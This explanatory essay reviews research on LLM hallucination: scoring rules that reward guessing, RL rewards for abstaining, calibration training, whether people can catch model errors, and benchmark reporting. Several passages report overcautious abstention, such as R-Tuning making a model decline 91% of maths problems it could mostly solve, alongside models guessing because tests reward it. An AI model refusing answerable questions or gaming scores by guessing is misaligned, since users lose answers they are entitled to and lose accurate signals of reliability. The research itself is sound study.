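In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using two versions of each prompt. The closed-rubric version contained only the question, while the open-rubric version also explained how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions.

The error penalties were 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the model was told to make its best guess. At penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the prompt described the equivalent reward for abstaining, which was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 of a point. Results were similar in a small trial where the prompt described the penalties instead. The table gives points per 100 questions at penalties of 0 and 1.

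| Model | Accuracy, closed → open rubric | Net score, closed → open rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 71 | 43 → 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 50 | 5 → 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 49 | 2 → 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 46 | 7 → 14 |

Telling the models the scoring rule raised every model's net score, by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 20 for Grok 4. Telling them to guess changed accuracy little, except for Opus 4.5, which gained 9 points. Opus had been declining to answer about a third of the questions and evidently could have answered some of them correctly.

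With the same instruction, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%) and had a slightly lower error rate (76.7% against 79.3%). So o4-mini's lead with a closed rubric came from guessing more often.

In all but one case, the four larger models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But their negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that they still answered too often. They either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't apply the rule they were given.

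The models ran at default settings, and the experiment wasn't designed to rank them. It's also unclear whether the OpenAI model was GPT-5, as the paper lists, or GPT-5.2, as listed in *Reproducing the experiments*, OpenAI's guide to the code. Both documents give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they seem to describe the same run.

### When a consistency check pays

Kalai and colleagues also wanted to know whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

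| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Each cell shows the score without the check, then with it. With a closed rubric, the check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. With an open rubric, it raised every model's score at all penalties, including those of 3 and 9.

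The gains in open-rubric accuracy need careful interpretation because the check worked differently at a penalty of 0. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers lose no points, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. A developer could use the same method to raise accuracy on an ordinary test. The open rubric lets one system choose between these procedures based on the penalty, whereas with a closed rubric it has to behave the same way whatever the penalty is.

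For GPT-5, the check alone raised the net score to 28, while stating the rule alone raised it only to 18. Comparing two answers apparently exposed uncertainty that the model didn't act on when given only the rule. However, the check takes three calls to the model per question instead of one.

### Can models do the sum?

A model may guess too much because it is overconfident, or because it has low confidence in its answer but fails to work out that guessing lowers its expected score. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, distinguishes between these two causes. It tested six older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024, on three multiple-choice exams: MedQA, which covers medicine; MMLU, which covers a broad range of subjects; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

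The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the harshest condition, a wrong answer lost eight times as many points as a right one gained, so answering improved the expected score only when the model was more than 89% confident. In one of the mild conditions, a wrong answer lost a quarter as many points as a right one gained. Since every question had four options, even a blind guess gained points on average in that condition.

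The researchers compared this prompt with one that didn't mention scoring. They also tried splitting the task into three requests: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, then decide whether to submit it. The table gives average points per 100 questions, with a right answer worth 1 point.

| Exam and penalty | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Three requests |
|---|---|---|---|
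| MedQA, *L* = 8 | −62 | −57 | −16 |
| MMLU, *L* = 8 | −41 | −36 | 1 |
| GPQA, *L* = 8 | −366 | −347 | −131 |
| MedQA, *L* = 0.25 | 77 | 77 | 74 |
| MMLU, *L* = 0.25 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| GPQA, *L* = 0.25 | 35 | 34 | 30 |

Stating a penalty of 8 for wrong answers barely helped. On GPQA, the average score rose by 19 points, which a model could gain by withholding two or three wrong answers in every hundred. On the other exams, the improvement was equivalent to withholding less than one. Splitting the task helped far more, but the average rose above zero, the score for refusing every question, only on MMLU.

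Under an extreme version of the rule, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. Wu, Tam and colleagues then offered the models a gamble with the same points and four boxes to choose from, but no question to answer. Across 100 different wordings, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

So the models could usually recognise a bad bet, but they often failed to do so while also solving a problem. In one response, a model that was 95% confident correctly calculated an expected gain of 0.55 points and decided to answer. In another, with the same confidence and penalty, it decided that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. The models calculated the expected gain explicitly much more often when the task was split into separate requests.

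Reasoning models still had this problem. On GPQA, with a penalty of 8 for wrong answers, o3-mini scored −169 when the rule was hidden and −174 when the prompt stated it. Using three requests raised its score to −52. DeepSeek-R1 scored −168, −141 and −23 under the same three conditions.

These results don't show how well current models follow a rule, and the large gains of GPT-5 and Grok 4 on SimpleQA suggest that newer ones do better. But the experiment does suggest a practical remedy, which is to have the model give an answer and a confidence, and have an ordinary program compare the confidence with the threshold. The model then only has to judge how likely it is to be right, though that is still hard.

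Splitting the task lowered scores when penalties were low, because the models still refused some questions on which a guess would have gained points on average. For those cases, Wu, Tam and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse.

### What if nobody states a penalty?

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A high open-rubric score is therefore evidence that a model can withhold answers it is unsure of when asked, but much weaker evidence that it will do so in ordinary use.

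Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which don't tell the model the scoring rule, are closer to real use. They say a closed test with scores suited to each situation could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be. They still argue for stating the rule, because students guess more in exams than in everyday life, and a model that can tell when it is taking an exam can do the same. They say current tests leave models "always in exam mode".

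This reply seems right about testing, but it doesn't settle what to do in everyday use. A company could state a penalty in the instructions that accompany every conversation, but it would have to choose one penalty for users with very different needs. Alternatively, it could train the model to hold back from answering without being told to. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty, so some developers have evidently found ways to produce this behaviour.

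### Training with a reward for holding back

The simplest way to penalise guessing during reinforcement learning is to give a wrong answer a lower reward than an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions.

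Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model respond to each question several times. It then reinforces the responses that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer and one "I don't know".

1. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both responses earn −1. Neither is above average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.
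2. Under the three-way reward, they earn −1 and 0. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

If the group contains a correct answer and an abstention instead, the abstention scores below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. A model can therefore learn from the same reward to abstain on questions it always gets wrong and to answer those it sometimes gets right.

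The team trained instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested both models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell gives correct and wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
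| Llama, no documents | 32 / 53 | 37 / 63 | 31 / 21 |
| Llama, with documents | 38 / 54 | 52 / 48 | 44 / 19 |
| Qwen, no documents | 23 / 61 | 29 / 71 | 19 / 13 |
| Qwen, with documents | 39 / 47 | 48 / 50 | 38 / 15 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest accuracy in every row and almost eliminated abstention, but it also increased wrong answers in three of the four rows. Per 100 questions, the three-way reward produced 6 to 10 fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. The model trained with the three-way reward therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.3 points.

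Shi and colleagues changed the training questions and the reward together, so their experiment could not separate the effects of the two. This experiment kept the questions and the method the same and changed only the reward for abstaining. It is the most direct evidence so far that a right-or-wrong reward makes a model guess, at least for models of this size.

The models also tended to abstain on questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly. Without documents, the share of Llama's attempts that were wrong fell from 62% to 40%, whereas withholding answers at random would have left it unchanged. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama with documents abstained on 84.5% and gave wrong answers to the other 15.5%. When trained with the right-or-wrong reward instead, it answered nearly all of them wrongly.

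### When is a model too cautious?

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1. Answering is the better choice when this is above the reward for abstaining, which gives the thresholds in the table. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

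| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The team concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance and that 0.5 encourages too much abstention. But they judge the models by net score, which subtracts only one point for each wrong answer. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 lost 6.1 correct answers per 100 questions and prevented 3.6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is penalized by more than about 1.7 points. With a penalty of 3, which matches the 75% threshold, the model with the 0.5 reward scores 3 and the model with the 0 reward scores −2.

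Some training makes models more cautious than any sensible penalty would justify. For comparison, Wei, Yang and colleagues used an existing method, R-Tuning. They had the model answer each training question 256 times, relabelled the question "I don't know" if every answer was wrong, and then trained the model to imitate the labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model declined to answer 91% of the problems and got 2% right. It had got 83% right before the training.

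Models can also abstain on questions they usually get right when they try. *CalibraRL* (2026) examines questions to which a model working from retrieved documents sometimes gave an answer and sometimes replied "I don't know". On many of these questions, few of the attempted answers were right, so abstaining made sense. But on some, more than half were right, and on others nearly all were. A fixed reward for abstaining ignores this difference, though comparing responses within a group partly accounts for it.

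### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Instead of teaching a model to abstain, a developer can teach it to state an honest confidence and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and rewarded it with

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.81.

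If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An impossible date given with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score but a reward of 0, while a guess with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would get an average reward of 0.36.

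The logarithmic score doesn't work the same way, because its penalty has no limit. If it replaced the Brier term, the 60% guess would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, separately on mathematics questions and on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA examples so that the model would often be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

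| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 39 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 26 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 10 | 0.17 |

The Brier term greatly reduced overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than one point on each test. It didn't reduce wrong answers, because the model still answered every question, including the 38% of HotpotQA questions it got wrong.

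The trained model's confidence was a limited guide to which answers were wrong. On HotpotQA, a model that always gave 62% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than the trained model's 0.21. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time. A user who discarded the least confident answers would lose many correct ones too.

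Training improved calibration much more than prompting did. When the team asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points even when the team told it to skip the analysis.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward by averaging a penalised score over all thresholds. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Accuracy was 36% after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 40% with the Brier version, but the difference could easily be chance on so few problems. With a 50% cut-off, the model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one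 on 39% of problems after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and on 78% with the Brier version.

### Teaching one model to follow any threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues had first tried a more direct approach, putting a randomly chosen threshold *t* in each training prompt and penalising wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*). Ideally, the model would then adjust to any threshold the user set. Instead, it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it was often less accurate than a model trained the ordinary way.

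They blamed the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause in GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. That division can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If a model gives two wrong answers and two abstentions, for example, the wrong answers end up with the same score whether the penalty is large or small.

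| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −9, −9, 0, 0 |
| After subtracting the average | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −4.5, −4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The model receives the same training signal in both cases, although the penalty for one error is nine times the penalty for the other. The size of the penalty affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

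He and colleagues removed the division. A few examples with very high thresholds, and therefore very large penalties, could then dominate the training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds as training went on. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor doesn't change the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of attempted answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. If the averages are treated as one test, correct answers fell from about 55 to 41 per 100 questions and wrong ones from about 26 to 10. Models trained by the earlier method hardly changed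 as the threshold rose.

So one small model can learn to adjust to a stated threshold, which earlier researchers had doubted. But its answers are not yet as accurate as the threshold implies. A user who asked for 90% confidence would expect at least 90% of the answers to be right, but on average 81% were.

### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

The benefits of the three-way reward carried over fairly well to other factual questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG, but its error rate on HotpotQA without documents fell from 54% to 19%, while its accuracy fell only from 34% to 33%. On Natural Questions, its error rate fell from 49% to 31% and its accuracy stayed at 44%. On the school mathematics problems, the error rate fell less, from 16% to 13%, and accuracy rose from 83% to 85%.

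The gain in calibration carried over only partly to other question sets. After HotpotQA training with the Brier term, Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 21 points on six other sets, compared with 3 points on HotpotQA. That was still much lower than the error on those six sets before any training, which was 40 points and rose to 46 after right-or-wrong training. Accuracy on the six sets was slightly higher with the Brier term than with right-or-wrong training, at 56% against 54%.

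One variant did become less accurate on new subjects. Before its mathematics training, the team taught it to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. It became the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 48% for the untrained model. The team suspects that imitating the analyses made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier.

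In a harder test, Wu, Liu and colleagues ran their mathematics model directly on SimpleQA, where it got only about 6% of the questions right. They report that its calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and call calibration a skill independent of factual knowledge. Their figures support the weaker claim that the error fell from 82 points in the original model to 46, which is close to Gemini's 45 but well above Grok 4's 31.

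With a 50% cut-off, the trained model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of the SimpleQA questions, up from 14% for the original. It had right answers to only about 6% of the questions, so abstaining every time would have scored about 94%. On the remaining 46%, it either gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one. Since it could have withheld right answers on at most 6% of the questions, it answered at least 40% of them wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 50%, about half the original model's rate.

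## Can people predict and catch a model's errors?

Two models with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. People can guard against errors they expect and correct errors they notice, so the harm depends on which questions a model gets wrong and how noticeable its errors are. The three invented models below each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. The columns divide the questions into five groups of 20, from easiest to hardest for people.

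| Wrong answers | Easiest | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Scatter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slope | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A user who has time to check 20 answers and picks the hardest questions would catch all 20 of Step's errors, six of Slope's and four of Scatter's.

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model succeeds on questions people find easy and fails only on those they find hard. Step has perfect concordance and Scatter has none. Slope's errors become steadily more common as questions get harder, but a user still can't trust it on the easiest ones, so a correlation between errors and difficulty isn't enough.

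Zhou and colleagues, whose *Nature* study covered models up to 2023, therefore measured how close a model comes to answering every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and every harder one incorrectly. If success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as difficulty rises, their measure equals the curve's steepest slope. They convert a slope *x* into a score out of 100 with the formula 100*x*/(*x* + 1).

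### Errors on easy questions

The team measured the difficulty of sums by the number of digits to carry, anagrams by the number of letters, and geography questions by how little known the city was. They then converted each measure to the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92.

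The models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, and difficulty correlated strongly with correctness for every family and task except BLOOM on addition. But they still made errors at the easiest levels, where no LLaMA model got 60% right. Only GPT-4 had a safe range, in science, where it was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. This is a weaker finding than Andreas Kaltenbrunner's summary for Science Media Centre Spain, which was that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. Uneven improvement can still mislead users, because someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will probably not check its answer to "Add 3913 and 92", the paper's example of a simple request that models can get wrong.

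A model could handle hard questions more safely by declining to answer them, but non-answers seldom became more common as questions got harder. Some of the later GPT and LLaMA models showed weak correlations between difficulty and non-answers on a few tasks. In other cases, non-answers rose at first and then levelled off while wrong answers kept increasing. The tuned models' non-answers more often admitted a lack of knowledge instead of being unusable text. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but there were too few of these admissions to make up for the general drop in non-answers.

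The evidence on newer models is mixed. Zhou and colleagues published examples from o1-preview and three other later models that show the same problems, but not how often they occur. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) is more encouraging. The models got nearly everything right, and their errors clustered on questions about changing science and questions that required revising a probability given new evidence. A geneticist who knew this could check those answers first. But these were structured multiple-choice questions, and the study warns against treating the scores as evidence of reliability in a clinic.

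### When rewording changes the answer

Errors are also harder to predict if they depend on how the user words the question. Zhou and colleagues asked every question in 15 wordings and calculated what they call prompting stability.

1. Take a question and wording that produced a correct answer, pick another wording at random, and find the probability that the answer is still correct.
2. Do the same for responses that were not correct, and find the probability that the response is still not correct.
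3. Average the two probabilities, which gives a number between 0.5 and 1, and rescale it to run from 0 to 100.

The three invented models below all have 50% accuracy.

| Pattern of correct answers | Stability |
|---|---|
| Half the questions in every wording, the rest in none | 100 |
| Half the questions in 80% of wordings, the rest in 20% | 36 |
| Every question in half the wordings | 0 |

In the second row, for example, a response that was correct in one wording has a 68% chance of being correct in another, and a response that was not correct has the same chance of again being not correct. That 68% is 36% of the way from 50% to 100%.

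Users can learn which questions a stable model gets wrong. When a model's answers change with the wording of a question, the consistency check described earlier can expose errors, but it misses mistakes the model repeats in every wording.

The tuned models were less sensitive to wording than the raw ones, whose results varied widely even for plain addition, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Certain wordings produced fewer errors than average on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on a hard question could get more errors on easy ones.

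A model can give different answers to the same question, even when the wording is identical. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 hypotheses as true or false, ten times each. According to SciTechDaily, its answers were consistent in about 73% of cases. The free version's accuracy was 76.5% in 2024 (ChatGPT-3.5) and 80% in 2025 (ChatGPT-5 mini).

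Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes this 80% accuracy as 60% better than chance, meaning a coin toss. A coin toss is too easy to beat here, because ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses. If that figure comes from the 2025 test, at most about 24% of the hypotheses were false, because a larger share would have kept accuracy below 80%. A program that always answered "true" would then have scored at least about 76%.

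Some failures are easy to notice. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating assessment, running each three times. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. A missing result is less likely to mislead anyone than a complete and plausible wrong one.

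### What people expected and what they accepted

Zhou and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Most were not experts in the subjects.

The first study compared how hard people expected tasks to be with how well people did on them and how confident they felt. Zhou and colleagues used the answers to choose their measures of difficulty and build the 0-to-100 scale. Because these measures predicted the models' accuracy well, the team concludes that people can roughly tell which questions a model is more likely to get wrong.

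In the second study, participants judged whether a model's response was correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. The most dangerous mistake was accepting a wrong answer as correct. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that people typically accepted 10% to 40% of wrong answers.

Engadget describes the range as a share of wrong answers, but the paper refers to how often people accepted wrong answers among all responses that gave an answer, right or wrong. If the range is a share of all those responses, people accepted a larger proportion of the wrong ones than Engadget's description implies. For example, if half the answers were wrong and people accepted wrong answers in 20% of all cases, they accepted 40% of the wrong answers.

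Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums, or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking is simple. People can see whether a word uses the right letters, but few know from memory which city near Altea has the most inhabitants. Outside those two areas, Zhou and colleagues found very few difficulty levels at which people accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the model to be safe to use.

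Participants could recognise hard questions but didn't reject more answers to them, even though the models made more mistakes there. According to the research team's EurekAlert news release, this happened despite the "I'm not sure" option and was due to overconfidence. A reader who distrusted answers to hard questions would have avoided many of the errors.

Co-author José Hernández-Orallo concluded that "Humans are not able to supervise these models," according to Engadget. That is too strong if the range of 10% to 40% is a share of wrong answers, because people did not approve the other 60% to 90%. If a model gave 40 wrong answers in 100, readers like these would approve between 4 and 16 of them. That might be tolerable for trivia, but not for drug doses. Specialists might do better in their own field, while the more polished answers of newer models might be harder to judge.

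Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting much more data on what people find difficult and which errors they overlook, then training models to avoid those errors in particular. For medicine and other critical fields, they also suggest using models that can decline to answer or a separate AI system that checks the output.

### Red herrings in an economics exam

Akimitsu's 2026 microeconomics experiment gives more recent evidence on how wrong answers look. An irrelevant passage, or red herring, lowered the accuracy of 38 models by about 12 points on average. The experiment produced 45,402 scored responses, and half the prompts ended with "Provide a complete explanation."

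Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses against worked solutions. For prompts that required an explanation, Grok also checked whether the reasoning matched the solution and whether the final answer followed from that reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,750 of these responses and agreed with Grok on 97.6% of them.

| Version | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Answer follows from reasoning |
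|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested, no red herring | 55% | | |
| No explanation requested, red herring | 44% | | |
| Explanation requested, no red herring | 62% | 58% | 86% |
| Explanation requested, red herring | 49% | 46% | 85% |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but it didn't make the models less susceptible to the red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate to begin with, but the red herring still lowered their accuracy from 67% to 55%. Models with no reasoning mode fell from 44% to 30%, and the difference between the drops could easily be due to chance.

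The red herring made correct reasoning much rarer but hardly changed how often the final answer followed from the reasoning shown. When the prompt asked for an explanation and included a red herring, 85% of responses were coherent in this sense but only 49% were correct. Even if every correct response was coherent, at least 35 of the 51 wrong ones in every hundred must have been coherent too. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have accepted most of the errors.

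In most of the experiment's wrong answers, the conclusion didn't contradict the argument, so one obvious sign of error was missing. The red herring also didn't increase the number of tokens the models produced or the cost of the responses, so neither measure could be used to spot the errors. The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show that the explanations persuaded anyone.

The models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to where a red herring would make them fail. Akimitsu asked each model to rate every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, then split the pairs of problem and model into four groups by rating. The red herring cut accuracy from 67% to 49% in the group rated easiest, but only from 38% to 32% in the group rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the red herring couldn't lower accuracy on pairs where the model gave no correct answers even without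 it, and these made up 42% of the hardest group but 14% of the easiest.

Akimitsu infers that the red herring does the most damage on the problems a human reviewer is least likely to check. But the models rated the difficulty of the problems, and economists might find different ones easy. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask people how difficult they expect the same problems to be, as in the first study by Zhou and colleagues.

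### What makes readers suspicious?

Readers pick up on some signs of error. In a preliminary study, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Participants treated contradictory statements in an explanation as a sign that the response was unreliable. They also looked for sources to verify details, and were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when those sources gave helpful information.

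Together with the economics results, this suggests that sources may help readers catch errors more dependably than contradictions do. A contradiction can alert a reader only if the wrong answer contains one, and in most of the exam's wrong answers, at least the conclusion matched the reasoning. A source lets the reader compare the answer with something outside it. Sources help less with a long derivation, which someone has to work through.

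People may also check less as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop fact-checking altogether if AI is right often enough, though this is a prediction, not a measurement. The share of answers that are wrong and get past a reader is the error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, so less checking can offset a lower error rate.

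| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 20 | 10 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions | 6 | 7 |

In this invented case, the newer model makes half as many errors, but its users act on slightly more errors. If users had stayed as careful as before, they would have acted on only three.

### When different models make the same mistake

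A user who can't judge an answer might ask a second model. Agreement between the two models is less reassuring the more often they make the same mistake. Suppose each gets 90% right on a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

| How their errors overlap | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, wrong options picked at random | 81% | 0.4% |
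| Half their errors identical, the rest on different questions | 90% | 5.6% |
| All their errors identical | 100% | 10% |

If two models make unrelated errors, checking that they agree reduces the risk of accepting a wrong answer from 10% to 0.4%. If half their errors are identical, the risk falls only to 5.6%. If all are identical, the risk stays at 10% and the agreement gives false reassurance.

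In the medical genetics test, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. They may have learned the same associations or trained on overlapping text, but the study notes that this evidence is indirect and can't identify the cause.

The models may also have given the same wrong answer because one wrong option was more plausible than the rest, or they may all have been right and been marked wrong by an outdated answer key, which is a particular risk for questions about changing science. Because the scores were nearly perfect, there were few errors to compare. The result therefore shows that models can share mistakes but gives little idea of how often they do so in other subjects.

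In the economics exam, 37 of the 38 models were less accurate with the red herring. So a second model given the same prompt would probably be vulnerable to the same passage, although the published averages don't show whether the models reached the same wrong answers. Akimitsu recommends checking against a verified answer or an independent solver, or changing the problem in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For a sum, the independent solver can be a calculator, which doesn't depend on the models' training text.

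## How should a test be run and reported so that wrong answers are visible?

Most people who choose a model rely on published test results because they can't check thousands of answers themselves. The procedure below counts wrong answers separately from abstentions and shows whether a model abstains when it should.

1. Check the reference answers, and decide what counts as correct, wrong and abstained before seeing any results.
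2. Ask every question without mentioning scoring, since this is closest to ordinary use.
3. Ask the same questions with an instruction always to answer. Accuracy in this run mostly reflects knowledge, because caution no longer lowers it.
4. Ask them again, allowing the model to abstain and telling it how many points a wrong answer costs. Repeat this at several penalties, such as 1, 3 and 9, to see whether the model becomes more cautious as errors cost more.
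5. Grade every run by the same instructions, and have people check a sample of each grade for each model.
6. Publish *c*, *i* and *a* for each run and each subject, then the scores at several penalties.

Telling models to answer every question can change which one scores higher. Without that instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but when Kalai and colleagues told both to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. These scores are still an imperfect measure of knowledge, because GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions even when told to guess, and on a multiple-choice test lucky guesses would inflate both models' scores.

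*The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends reporting abstention rates for each type of problem. Abstaining is right when the model has no way to get the answer, such as the current time in a particular village when it has no clock or web access. On answerable questions, abstaining may only mean that the model has little knowledge, and a single combined rate would not separate the two cases.

The language of the questions also affects how often a model declines to answer and how often it is wrong. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 938 questions about Korean culture, in Korean and in English translation. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 0.2% of the questions in Korean and 40.5% in English. Its error rate was 84% in Korean and 32% in English, so a tester who used only the English version would greatly underestimate how often people asking in Korean get wrong answers.

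### A worked results table

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to two invented models, X and Y, under five different prompts. The scores are points per 100 questions.

| Prompt | X: correct / wrong / abstained | Y: correct / wrong / abstained | Penalty applied | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 510 / 440 / 50 | 430 / 60 / 510 | 0 | 51 | 43 |
| Always answer | 520 / 475 / 5 | 540 / 450 / 10 | 0 | 52 | 54 |
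| Penalty of 1 stated | 490 / 340 / 170 | 470 / 70 / 460 | 1 | 15 | 40 |
| Penalty of 3 stated | 470 / 280 / 250 | 420 / 40 / 540 | 3 | −37 | 30 |
| Penalty of 9 stated | 450 / 240 / 310 | 330 / 20 / 650 | 9 | −171 | 15 |

An accuracy leaderboard would publish only the scores in the first row, where X leads by eight points. The counts beside those scores show that X also gave 380 more wrong answers than Y. Y is slightly ahead in the second row, so X's lead came from answering more often rather than from greater knowledge.

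The last three rows show how well each model follows the scoring rule. At a penalty of 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. Y was right in 94% of its attempts, but X was right in only 65%.

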